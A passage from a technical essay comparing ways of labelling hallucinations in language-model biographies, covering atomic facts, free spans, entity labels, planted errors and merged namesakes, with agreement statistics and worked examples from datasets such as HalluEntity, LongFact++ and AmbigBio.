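The last column affects how to read a FActScore. The instructions describe irrelevant facts as ones that should be removed from the biography, but the published scores include them in the denominator, which lowers the system's score. PerplexityAI's score drops the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the request. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a biography of John Estes produced four facts about the actor William Estes. A reader would call that an error, so the penalty seems fair. It is less clearly fair when the irrelevant fact is a true statement about a television programme.

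An agreement of 88 to 96% is high, but it doesn't include disagreement over how to split the text, because both annotators received the same list of facts. Splitting the text differently can change the score a great deal. Suppose another annotator divides Varga's orchestral career into three facts: she worked with the Danube Radio Orchestra, she did so from 1988 to 1996, and she directed it. The reference page supports two of these. With the birth date, three of the sentence's six facts are supported, so it scores 50% instead of 20%.

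Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the conflicting labels to debatable facts, such as whether producing one music video made the actor Chadwick Boseman "a producer". FActScore assumes that such cases don't arise, and they are at least uncommon in biographies.

#### Why rewriting breaks the link to the text

An atomic fact is a new sentence, and its words don't have to match those in the biography. "Ilse Varga was born on 4 May 1951" and "Ilse Varga was born in Graz" both draw on the single word "born" in the biography. One fact is true and the other is false, so "born" has no obvious label. Both facts also contain "was", which doesn't appear in the biography.

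Atomic-fact labels are enough for scoring a model, but a detector that scores each token as the model writes must be trained on labels attached to those tokens. Obeso and colleagues give this as their reason for not using atomic facts, and Yeh and colleagues had to map FActScore's labels back onto the original biographies before they could use them.

Rewriting can also shift the meaning, so that the annotator judges a claim the biography didn't quite make. If "led the orchestra" becomes "was the leader of the orchestra", a British annotator may take it to mean the principal first violinist, which is much closer to the reference page.

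#### The equal-weight assumption

FActScore weights all facts equally, so an invented crime lowers the score no more than a wrong graduation year. Min and colleagues list this equal weighting as one of their assumptions. It keeps the score simple, but it also means that FActScore can't measure harm.

Weighting all atomic facts equally also raises the score of a sentence padded with minor facts that are correct. One generated sentence in the FActScore data names three television programmes in which the singer Ylona Garcia supposedly appeared, but Wikipedia supported only one of the appearances. The sentence still scores 50%, because it yields eight atomic facts and four are supported. Those four include the facts that "ASAP" is a television programme and that its name stands for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party".

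Weighting facts by severity could fix this in principle, but someone would have to decide how many wrong job titles equal one false claim of a crime, and no choice would be neutral. It would be simpler to report damaging claims separately. The list of atomic facts already contains the information needed, so the problem is with averaging the facts rather than with using them as the unit. Atomic facts are the best of the four units for comparing models or for checking a finished biography claim by claim against a source.

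### Spans and the problem of boundaries

Span annotation keeps the original text and lets annotators mark any part of it. For *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model responses based on supplied passages, annotators saw the passages next to responses from six models. They highlighted the exact words containing hallucinated information and assigned each highlight one of four types. Two people labelled each response independently, and their labels were consistent for 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, so they agreed more often on whether a response contained an error than on where it was.

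This is partly because annotators can notice the same mistake but mark different words. In the Varga sentence, three annotators who all notice the false birthplace might mark "Graz", "in Graz" and "born on 4 May 1951 in Graz". A common measure of overlap, *intersection over union*, divides the number of characters that both annotators marked by the number that at least one of them marked. "Graz" has four characters and "in Graz" has seven, so those two annotators score 4/7, or 0.57. "Graz" and the longest version score 4/26, or 0.15.

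Real examples are harder to annotate. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, the dataset for a competition in which 43 teams tried to detect hallucinated spans in 14 languages. One item, reproduced in *Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025), asks what Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for. The model's answer misspells her surname and says she won a silver medal at the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China. Van Staveren, a Dutch swimmer, won her gold in Los Angeles in 1984, so "silver" and "2008" are clearly wrong. Beijing did host the 2008 games, so an annotator who has already marked "2008" could reasonably mark "Beijing, China" as well or leave it unmarked. Someone also has to decide whether the misspelling counts as a hallucination.

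Mu-SHROOM records disagreement between annotators. Each token has a *soft label*, the share of annotators who marked it, and a *hard label*, which shows whether a majority marked it. If all three annotators mark "Graz" and two of them also mark "in", the soft labels are 1 and 0.67. Soft labels preserve disagreement that a single answer would hide, but hard labels can still cover only part of a word. In the Chinese data, the majority marked only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer".

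Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, tested whether people agree more when they correct the text than when they highlight it. Forty participants edited the 150 Chinese test answers until they were accurate, with help from Google or GPT-4o, and the researchers treated every deleted token as hallucinated. Four people edited each answer. Agreement between annotators, which the researchers computed token by token, was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original highlighting. The effect of requiring unanimity is even more striking:

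| Share of annotators who must agree | Tokens marked by highlighting | Tokens deleted in rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

The figures are averages. When every annotator had to agree, about 85% of the highlighted tokens disappeared, against about 42% of the deleted ones.

Correcting a text seems to produce more consistent labels, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Up to six people highlighted each answer, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four. The figure of 0.462 is also suspiciously low, because annotators who tossed a coin for every token would score about 0.5. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers reconstructed the original votes from the soft labels.

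Some of the extra "hallucinations" found by rewriting are true statements about the wrong subject. In one example, a model named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence no longer belonged in the answer. FActScore's annotators would have marked it Irrelevant.

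Another way to get consistent boundaries is to have a language model draw them. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Models Lie, We Learn* for PsiloQA, a dataset of short answers in 14 languages. They gave GPT-4o each answer together with a correct answer and the relevant Wikipedia passage, and told it to tag the individual words that didn't fit, not whole answers. This cost about $535 for a dataset with more than 63,000 training examples. They roughly estimate that labelling the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* by hand cost about $3,000, for around a tenth as many examples.

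To check GPT-4o's labels, three people marked 100 of the English answers. Their average overlap with one another was 76.8%, and GPT-4o's overlap with their combined marks was 71.0%. This is a good result for GPT-4o, perhaps better than it looks, because Rykov and colleagues combined the human marks by taking every character that any of the three had marked. That makes the human spans as wide as possible and lowers the score of an annotator who marks narrowly. However, most answers in PsiloQA have exactly one false span, usually of fewer than five words, and annotators have more to disagree about in a biography with several errors in a sentence.

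Disagreements about where a span starts and ends also affect detector scores. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, illustrate their task with a summary of US employment law that has "twenty or more employees" where the source has "four to fifteen". They call the whole phrase hallucinated, but then write that an ideal model should detect the word "twenty". A detector that flagged only "twenty" would find the error but lose recall if the reference label covered the whole phrase.

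The first token of a false span is especially hard to predict. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to label each token as the beginning of a false span, inside one, or outside any. On text from three small models, the best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.28 to 0.35 for beginnings and from 0.46 to 0.80 for insides. Gupta and Buscaldi cite rarity as a cause, since only 57 of 11,914 tokens in one test set began a span. Arbitrary boundaries could also contribute, because if some annotators start a span at "in" and others at "Graz", classifiers have no consistent rule to learn.

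Free spans are best for correcting text, because an editor wants to see the faulty words and can tolerate a highlight that is a word too long. Of the four units, only free spans can mark "led" in its original position without first splitting up the whole sentence.

### The case for entities

Obeso and colleagues chose entities because they wanted to flag errors while the model was still writing. A sentence can't be labeled until it is finished, and atomic facts can't be labeled until someone or something has then rewritten the sentence as atomic facts. "Graz" is complete after nine of the Varga sentence's 23 words, so a detector can score it immediately.

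Entities are also convenient to check, because each has a fixed position in the text and a person or program can search for it together with the subject's name. Annotators have less to decide about where an entity begins and ends than they do with a free span. For example, they mark the name of a town without having to decide whether to include the "in" before it. Obeso and colleagues argue that labeling only entities misses little, since false claims typically contain an invented or misused entity.

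Their own data show that the boundaries are not always clear. In a legal text, their labelling system marked "at his residence in San Diego" as a single false item, although only "San Diego" is a name. They also discuss the span "born in 2002", where only the last two digits may be wrong. These problems are smaller than the ones free marking causes, but they blur the distinction between an entity and a span.

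A more serious problem is that someone has to decide which entity to mark as wrong. Graz is a real city, and "Graz" is wrong only as Varga's birthplace. An entity label records whether a claim is true, but it is attached to one of the names in the claim. The choice is easy for a birthplace, because the subject of the biography is fixed and only the town can be wrong.

In other false claims, several words could be marked as the error. Varga played in the Danube Radio Orchestra from 1988 to 1996 but did not lead it, so an annotator who can label only names must either accept the claim that she led it or mark a correct name as false. Yeh and colleagues use broader units, so "led" can be labeled, but neutral words such as "on" then need labels too, and count as true.

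Even when one of the entities in a sentence must be wrong, it may be impossible to say which. Suppose a biography has Varga winning the Halm Prize in 1987, but according to a fuller reference page she won the Kessel Prize in 1987 and the Halm Prize in 1990. Changing either the prize or the year would make the sentence true, so two careful annotators could mark different entities, and a detector that agreed with one would count as wrong under the other's labels. Atomic-fact labels avoid this problem because "Varga won the Halm Prize in 1987" is unsupported whichever entity is wrong. Entity labels are the best choice for warnings shown while the text is being generated, provided that most errors can be traced to a particular entity, as the birthplace error can.

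## How entity labels are made and how accurate they are

Labelling a biography entity by entity is slow, because someone has to find every entity in the text and look each one up. The two main datasets, HalluEntity and LongFact++, use language models to avoid most of this work. For HalluEntity, researchers took atomic facts that people had already checked and had a language model transfer the verdicts to the words of the biography. For LongFact++, a language model found the entities and checked them using web search.

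### HalluEntity: from fact labels to word labels

Yeh and colleagues started with ChatGPT's responses to 183 biography requests from the FActScore study and dropped the 26 refusals, which left 157 biographies. Each came with its labelled atomic facts. They counted supported facts as true and all others as false. They included irrelevant facts among the false ones because only 8.3% were irrelevant and most of those were related to unsupported facts.

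The next step was to attach the verdicts to words. For example, the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" splits into a true fact about the date and a false one about the town.

The procedure goes like this:

1. Split the sentence into words, then group the words that belong together, so that "March 9, 1941" becomes one unit.
2. Compare facts that have a similar structure and label the parts that differ. Here the date is true and the town is false.
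3. Label as true whatever the facts have in common ("was born") and any neutral words ("he", "on", "in").
4. If a fact has no similar partner, give its label to the most informative units in the sentence and label the rest true.

The second and third steps determine how to label a word like "born", which belongs to one true fact and one false fact. The fourth step requires more judgement, particularly for errors that don't fit any single entity.

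Yeh and colleagues put these rules and two worked examples in a prompt and had GPT-4o apply the rules to all the biographies. They then reviewed and corrected its output. They assumed every pronoun was correct, since "he" or "she" in a biography nearly always refers to the subject.

### How small units lower the error rate

The resulting dataset has 18,785 units, or about 120 per biography, and 15% of them are false. That percentage depends heavily on what counts as a unit. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a two-sentence biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew, four of the eight atomic facts (50%) are marked false. With the same verdicts, four of the text's 29 units (14%) are false: "American", "singer", her date of birth and "Cleveland, Ohio". The percentage is lower because the other 25 units are true, and 15 of those are punctuation marks or function words such as "in", "and"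 and "her".

The full dataset follows the same pattern. By the FActScore count, a ChatGPT biography had about 35 facts, of which about 42%, or roughly 15, were not supported. HalluEntity has about 18 false units per biography. The number of errors is similar, but HalluEntity counts more than three times as many items in total, so its error rate is lower. Phrases such as "strategic thinking" also add to the total, although they do describe the person and could be false.

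Some kinds of word are false far more often than others. The rates below are shares of words, not of units.

| Group | Share of words that are false |
| --- | --- |
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 11.7% |
| Named entities | often over 30% |
| Names of people | 13.4% |
| Words outside named entities | 18.2% |
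| First six words of a sentence | 9% |
| Middle of a sentence | 25% |
| Last six words of a sentence | 36% |

Most of these rates are above the overall figure of 15% because they count words, while the overall figure counts units, and false units tend to be longer. A false unit is usually a date, a place or a title, which has more words than a unit like "is" or "and". If about a third of the words in named entities are false, then a little over 20% of all words are, and the average false unit has about two and a half words, against one and a half for a true unit. Longer units also explain how 11.7% of prepositions can be false when the rules label neutral words true, since a preposition inside a longer unit takes that unit's label. In the other worked example, which Yeh and colleagues labelled by hand, "his roles in soap operas" is one unit, and if it were false, its "in" would be false too.

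Yeh and colleagues suggest that names of people have a low error rate because the prompt supplies the subject's name. A similar explanation probably applies to the start of a sentence. Sentences in a biography tend to open with the subject's name or a pronoun, and pronouns are assumed to be true. A phrase like "was born" often follows, and the rules label it true if two facts share it. The details that can be wrong come later. So the rise from 9% to 36% is partly due to ChatGPT and partly due to the labelling rules, and the dataset can't show how much is due to each.

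A detector with no information about the subject would do better than chance on HalluEntity by giving nouns and numbers higher scores than prepositions. A benchmark made only of the named entities would remove most of that advantage. Its base rate would be roughly 30%, so chance-level AUPRC would be about twice as high as on HalluEntity.

### How accurate the HalluEntity labels are

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the earlier preprint, reports the same dataset size and error rates and adds a two-part audit of the labels.

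GPT-4o divided a random subset of the biographies into units and labelled each unit true or false, repeating the process three times. The sets of units from the three runs had a Jaccard similarity (the number of units that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either) of 0.813. Where the units matched, the labels had a Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, of 0.984. GPT-4o was therefore less consistent about where to divide the text than about which units were false.

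In the other part, the researchers compared GPT-4o's output with their corrected version of it. The Jaccard similarity was 0.945, and Cohen's kappa for the labels was 0.940.

For a biography of 120 units, a Jaccard similarity of 0.945 means that about 117 units survived the correction unchanged. With 15% of units false, a kappa of 0.940 means that the correction changed about 1.5% of the labels on those 117 units, or nearly two per biography. That number is small relative to all 120 units, but less so relative to the 18 false ones.

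GPT-4o disagreed with itself even less often, on about 0.4% of labels. So the researchers found mistakes that GPT-4o tended to repeat from run to run, and high agreement between runs should not count as evidence that the labels are right. The researchers may also have missed some mistakes, because they reviewed GPT-4o's labels instead of labeling from scratch, and a reviewer can easily accept a plausible label.

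The larger limitation is that this audit checks only whether verdicts were transferred correctly from facts to words, not whether the verdicts were right. If a FActScore annotator marked a true birthplace Not-supported because Wikipedia doesn't mention it, the audit would count it as correct to label the town false.

Yeh and colleagues corrected some of these labels. GPT-4o occasionally labelled a unit true even though the fact behind it was marked Not-supported, and in those cases they searched Google and changed the label if necessary. This check is sensible, but it only catches cases in which GPT-4o departed from its instructions. When GPT-4o followed them, a true claim missing from Wikipedia was still labelled false. The check also means that most labels are based on Wikipedia but a few are based on the wider web, so "false" in HalluEntity is best read as "not supported by Wikipedia,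 with some exceptions".

### LongFact++: a model with web search

The number of biographies that people had already checked by hand limited HalluEntity's size. Obeso and colleagues wanted tens of thousands of labelled answers to train detectors, so they automated the checking too.

Their questions came from the 2,280 prompts of the LongFact benchmark and from LongFact++, their own set, which is about ten times as large. LongFact++ has four parts:

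| Type of prompt | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
| Questions about 1,000 narrow topics, 20 for each | 20,000 |
| Research questions that ask for references | 1,000 |
| Biographies | 500 |
| Landmark US court cases | 500 |

Obeso and colleagues took the names for the biographies from the FActScore study. They describe these people as famous, although that study deliberately included obscure people too. They added a sentence to the prompts asking for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates. This gives a detector plenty of entities to learn from, but probably makes the answers less accurate than answers to an ordinary request.

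Biographies are a small part of this material. The shared test set includes 1,000 LongFact++ prompts spread evenly over medicine, law, citations and biographies, so about 250 should be biographies. That leaves about 250 in a training pool of about 22,000 prompts. Obeso and colleagues drew 8,000 long-answer prompts from the pool for each of their two main models, and if they drew them at random, fewer than 100 were biographies. Detectors trained on this data have therefore learned about people mostly from answers on other subjects.

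Five open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, answered the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic with access to web search, then received each complete answer and did the following:

1. It extracted the people, organisations, locations, dates, quantities and citations, copying each one word for word and leaving out the surrounding text.
2. It searched the web for evidence about each one.
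3. It labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", with a short explanation.

Under the instructions, an entity had to be correct in context, so "Graz" should be labeled "Not Supported" when it is wrongly given as Varga's birthplace. Claude also had to ignore small technicalities and choose "Insufficient Information" instead of guessing about obscure claims.

A program then searched the original answer for each extracted span and discarded any it couldn't find, because Claude sometimes hallucinated too. In one case it flagged a $5 million investment in Facebook by Accel Partners as incorrect, though the answer had never mentioned Accel Partners. Finally, Obeso and colleagues merged "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" into a single label, hallucinated, and gave every token in a span that span's label. Tokens outside any span counted as not hallucinated.

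The instruction about obscure claims and the merging of labels can together cause true statements in biographies to be labelled hallucinations. If a little-known violinist won a regional prize in 1987 but no web page mentions it, a careful annotator should answer "Insufficient Information", and the merging then turns that answer into a hallucination label. These errors should be most common for people with the least web coverage, so a detector trained on the labels may partly learn to recognise obscurity.

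Claude also sometimes marked longer phrases instead of bare entities. The median span in one model's LongFact++ answers was five tokens long, and one in ten had 13 tokens or more. A random sample of 50 spans includes "1948" and "Samos, Greece", but also "four children together" and "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Similarly, *Enoki* (2026) reports that human annotators frequently mark a phrase containing the error instead of the smallest wrong part.

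### Three audits of LongFact++

Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in three ways.

In the simplest check, a person looked up 50 randomly chosen spans on the web without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude on 42 of them (84%). With so few spans, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The sample included only spans that Claude had marked, so this check does not measure how many errors Claude missed.

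To measure what Claude missed, the researchers needed texts in which they knew where every error was. They had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation, then had a model insert subtle errors such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Claude caught 729 of the 904 inserted errors (80.6%) and flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

All 175 planted errors that Claude missed were ones it had not marked as entities. It gave the right verdict on all 729 marked spans that overlapped a planted error. Better search results would therefore not have helped, but a prompt that made Claude go through the text sentence by sentence might have. Obeso and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

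Claude also flagged 15.8% of unaltered spans, which makes its perfect record on planted errors less impressive. An annotator that tends to label spans "hallucinated" will catch nearly every error but also mislabel many true statements. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and add that the test may overstate the system's accuracy, because facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the claims in ordinary model output.

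In the third check, the larger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers. Two existing detectors had an AUROC about 0.01 higher against the new labels than against the old ones, so the choice between the two Claude models hardly affects a detector's score. This is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, since two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

None of the checks looked at biographies separately, so applying their results to biographies involves some guesswork.

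### What these rates do to one biography

Suppose a biography contains 40 entities, 6 of them false, and the rates from the planted-error test apply. On average, Claude catches 80.6% of the 6 false entities, or 4.8, and misses 1.2. It also flags 15.8% of the 34 true ones, or 5.4. It therefore labels about 10 entities hallucinated, and 47% of those labels are right. The biography's error rate appears to be 26%, when it is actually 15%.

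Labels that mark an entity as correct are much more accurate. Nearly 29 true entities get this label, as do the 1.2 missed errors, so about 96% of the entities labeled correct are correct. Counting only the spans that Claude marked, about 86% of all labels are right, which is consistent with the 84% agreement in the human check.

The result depends strongly on how many errors there were to begin with:

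| False entities out of 40 | Caught | True entities wrongly flagged | "Hallucinated" labels that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16.1 | 3.2 | 84% |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 12% |

The method therefore works best on models that make many errors, and the models that Obeso and colleagues studied were fairly small by current standards. It would work badly on a model like gpt-5-thinking, which made errors in only 3.7% of its claims in biographies, even without browsing. At that rate, only about one in six "hallucinated" labels would be correct. Labelling the output of today's best models this way would require a far lower false positive rate, not just higher recall.

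Label errors also limit how well a detector can score. Against the labels in the middle row, a detector that correctly identified every entity as true or false would have an AUROC of only about 0.74, because more than half of the entities labelled hallucinated are true and it would rank them with the other true ones. Yet the best detectors in the paper reach about 0.90 on long answers.

There are at least two possible explanations. First, the real answers may contain a larger share of false entities than 15%, or Claude may wrongly flag fewer true ones in them. If half of the entities were false, the perfect detector would score 0.92. Second, the labelling mistakes may follow a pattern, such as a bias against obscure details, that a detector can learn along with the real errors. Part of the measured performance would then come from reproducing Claude's mistakes. Checking a few hundred labels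 by hand, including text that Claude left unmarked, would do much to settle the question.

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), other researchers train new detectors on a set of these annotations, which they describe as high-quality, so any errors in the labels carry over to those detectors.

A newer way to control such errors is to have two models label each claim and bring in people when they disagree. For *SeSE* (2025), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each labelled 7,407 claims about people and other subjects taken from FActScore and a second dataset, and human annotators decided the cases where the two models differed. This uses human time where it is most likely to matter, but a mistake that both models make goes straight into the data. By these labels, 28% of claims from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% from Gemini-3-Flash were false, so even fairly recent models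 can produce enough errors to study if the questions are hard enough. The labels apply to whole claims, however, so someone would still have to map them onto words.

### Natural errors and planted ones

HalluEntity and LongFact++ contain natural errors, meaning ones that a model made while answering a question. Nobody knows how many of these errors the annotators missed. Planting errors in true text avoids this problem, because whoever plants an error knows where it is and what the correct text was. It also takes much less work, because nobody has to look anything up.

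Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025), in *HalluVerse25*, built a whole dataset of biographical errors this way, in English, Arabic and Turkish. They selected 500 people from Wikidata, collected their Wikipedia pages and dropped any page with fewer than 20 sentences. GPT-4 picked five factual sentences from each remaining page. A random generator then chose one of three types of error for each sentence, and GPT-4 edited the sentence to introduce it:

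- An *entity error* replaces a name, place, date or similar item. One Turkish sentence moves a birth from Ryazan to Moscow.
- A *relation error* changes how things are connected, often through a verb or preposition. In one English sentence, the tide of the war turns "with Japan" instead of "against Japan".
- A *sentence error* makes the whole statement false.

Two native speakers of each language compared every edited sentence with its original and named the type of error, without knowing which type GPT-4 had been asked to produce. They rejected pairs that were ungrammatical, contained no real error or could not be checked, and settled disagreements by discussion.

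| Language | Pages used | Sentences, at five per page | Pairs kept | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 324 | 1,620 | 1,310 | 0.748 |
| Arabic | 214 | 1,070 | 828 | 0.719 |
| Turkish | 260 | 1,300 | 978 | 0.805 |

If GPT-4 returned five sentences for every page, the annotators rejected between 19% and 25% of the pairs. The kappa values are respectable, but they measure agreement on an easier task than fact-checking, because the annotators were given the correct sentence and only had to say how the other one differed. The values can't be compared with agreement figures from studies in which people had to find out whether a claim was true.

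Abdaljalil and colleagues also had to trust that the original sentences were correct, and their own instructions show how easily a false one can slip through. The prompt for entity errors gives GPT-4 three example pairs of original and edited sentences. The "original" is false in two of them, where Marie Curie wins both her Nobel Prizes in chemistry and Neil Armstrong lands on Mars. These mistakes are in the prompt, not the dataset, and GPT-4 may have understood the task anyway, but they could mislead a model that copies the examples closely.

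A more serious problem is that many planted errors don't resemble those models make. In one edited sentence, a companion of Muhammad wins the Nobel Prize for Physics. In another, *Time* magazine calls Ingmar Bergman the first director to discover life on Mars. A model asked for a biography of Bergman is very unlikely to write that, and more likely to give a real film the wrong year.

The difference between natural and planted errors matters most for detectors that rely on a model's own probabilities. Natural errors are hard to catch because the model gave them a high enough probability to write them. A planted error comes from outside and may well be improbable to the model reading it. A detector could therefore do very well at flagging improbable words in Wikipedia sentences and still miss a plausible but wrong birthplace. Yeh and colleagues make a similar criticism of older datasets built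 by altering human-written text, and give it as a reason for using ChatGPT's own biographies.

Planted errors need checking too. Two people reviewed each of 1,240 items with planted errors for *HAD* (2025), and only 66% of the items met the definition of the intended error type and the other quality criteria. The researchers repaired many of the rest by hand, and about 300 of the 1,124 errors in the final test set seem to be such repairs. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which extends HalluVerse25 to more tasks, still has two native speakers per language review the edits.

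Planted errors are useful for testing a human or machine annotator because they are the only practical way to measure what it misses, but they are a poor substitute for natural errors when training a detector or estimating how well it will work on real biographies. Someone has to decide where to put each planted error, and wrong dates and names are the easiest to plant, so a recall of 80.6% on such errors may be a poor guide to how well an annotator catches mistakes spread over a whole sentence.

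## Errors that no single entity carries

An annotator who checks every name in a sentence can still miss a mistake, because all the names may be real. Entity labels work only when a false claim contains something to mark, such as a wrong birthplace. Some errors in biographies meet this condition only partly or not at all.

### A false role in a real orchestra

The claim that Ilse Varga led the Danube Radio Orchestra, when she only played in it, is a *relational error*, a false statement made entirely of real entities, wrongly connected. An annotator could label it in at least four ways:

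| What the annotator marks | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "led" | It is the word an editor would change | It names nothing, so a scheme limited to names rules it out |
| "Danube Radio Orchestra" | It fits the scheme and records that something is wrong | It marks a correct name as false |
| The whole clause, from "led" to "1996" | It covers the error | It also marks the correct years as false |
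| Nothing | No correct name gets a false label | The error enters the data as correct text |

Obeso and colleagues instructed Claude to extract only the name but judge it in context, so it could mark the orchestra as an error or accept it, depending on how much of the context it used.

Claude marked some longer phrases instead of single entities, including "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The senator and the Senate are real, so any error must lie in what the phrase says about them. Obeso and colleagues defend such labels because the labels catch errors that a strict entity-only rule would miss, but they concede that this blurs what counts as an entity. They describe these spans as a minority, and four of the 50 randomly chosen spans they print contain a verb.

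How many relational errors Claude left unmarked is unknown, and the test with planted errors was not designed to measure this.

The best defense of entity labels is that this hardly matters because, as Obeso and colleagues put it, incorrect claims typically contain fabricated or misused entities. This defense is clearly right for invented papers and wrong birthplaces. But "misused" is a broad word. If it covers any real name in a false claim, then it also covers Varga's orchestra, and the defense becomes true almost by definition. It is then little help to an annotator who has to choose which name to mark.

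In HalluEntity, three quarters of the text is outside named entities. The error rate is 18.2% there and about a third inside entities, so roughly 60% of all false words are outside them. This figure overstates how many errors a check of named entities would miss, because many of those words belong to the same claims as a false name. But in the biography of Marianne McAndrew, one of the four false units was the word "singer", which an annotator looking only for names would have missed. Checking only named entities seems to work for most errors about where and when, and noticeably less well for errors about what somebody did.

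Atomic facts capture the false role, but they do worse with a false link between two true statements. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one does not cause the other. Chiang and Lee did not try to measure such errors and knew of no earlier work that had. In a biography, the false link can be more plausible. If a musician resigned in the year she was sued, a text saying she resigned because of the lawsuit may be false and damaging, yet a checker that splits it into a resignation and a lawsuit will find support for both.

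### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee study another way of combining true facts into a false text. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man in American football, both called Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports every fact in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100%, even though it describes two people as one.

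To find out how often this happens, they collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name in this collection, *AmbigBio*, belongs to 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved the five best-matching 100-word Wikipedia passages and told the model to write a biography using only those. They kept the article titles, including notes such as "(Swimmer)", so the model often had enough information to tell the namesakes apart.

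They then changed how FActScore checks the facts. The new score, *D-FActScore* (the D is for "disambiguation"), takes four steps:

1. Split the biography into atomic facts, as before.
2. Put two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge could think that they concern the same individual.
3. Match each group to the real person who fits its facts best.
4. Check each fact in the group against that person's Wikipedia page and no other.

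For a biography with |*A*| atomic facts, where *eᵢ* is the person matched to group *i*:

D-FActScore = (1/|*A*|) × Σ (facts in group *i* that the page of *eᵢ* supports)

Suppose 12 of a biography's 20 facts are true only of one person and the other 8 only of another person with the same name. FActScore is 100% whether or not the text distinguishes the two people. If the text reads as one life, all 20 facts form one group, the person who matches better accounts for 12 of them, and the D-FActScore is 60%. If the text makes clear that it covers two people, the facts form two groups and the D-FActScore is 100%.

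A model-generated biography of John Hemming shows this effect. It begins by describing the historian who explored the Amazon, then gives him one namesake's schooling and another's physics degree. It scores 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore.

Three freelance fact-checkers scored 300 of these biographies by hand, 100 from each of three models. The last two columns give averages per biography.

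| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | Individuals a reader perceives | Real people described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Chiang and Lee summarise the drop as 8% to 16%, which is the range for the two open models. Their ranking also reverses. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each fact accurate, while Tulu copied less and separated the people better.

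The gap between a model's FActScore and its D-FActScore has been interpreted as the model's tendency to merge people, but it probably also reflects a difference in how facts were checked. For FActScore, the fact-checkers accepted support from any Wikipedia page, while for D-FActScore they accepted it only from the page of the matched person. A true detail about a musician's orchestra that appears only in the orchestra's own article would therefore pass the first check and fail the second, even with no namesake involved. ChatGPT's results suggest that this difference matters, because its biographies described only about 0.1 more people than a reader would perceive, which seems too few to explain its six-point gap.

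The fact-checkers found it easier to group facts by individual than to check them. On the 30 biographies that two of them scored, they agreed on the number of individuals 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and on the labels of facts 74% to 85% of the time. An automatic version that used GPT-3.5 to group the facts counted individuals to within 0.1 per biography on average, but it was too lenient overall and found a gap of only 8.9 points for Llama.

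When a biography merges two people with the same name, its entities are hard to label because which ones are false depends on who the subject is. In the Hanley biography, 1970 is wrong if the subject is the swimmer, and 1936 is wrong if it is the other man. The request contained only a name, so it doesn't show which man was meant. D-FActScore uses the better match, which is reasonable but means that the "false" entities are just the ones in the minority. An annotator who searched for each date together with the name would find both confirmed and mark neither as an error.

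Because all facts still have equal weight and the biographies averaged 21 of them, one criminal conviction borrowed from a namesake would lower the D-FActScore by less than five points. (Such mix-ups have legal consequences too: Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.)

D-FActScore also can't detect an accurate biography of the wrong person. *AmbigDocs* (2024), a dataset of questions about shared names, separates a "merged answer", which mixes several people's facts, from an "ambiguous answer", which is correct for one of them but doesn't identify which. Chiang and Lee's models could also have described the wrong person. When the passages covered several people but the models wrote about just one, they picked the person with the most Wikipedia page views only 45% to 55% of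 the time.

### Shared names and newer models

The models Chiang and Lee tested all date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published AmbigBio results for current models. The closest recent work tests related skills.

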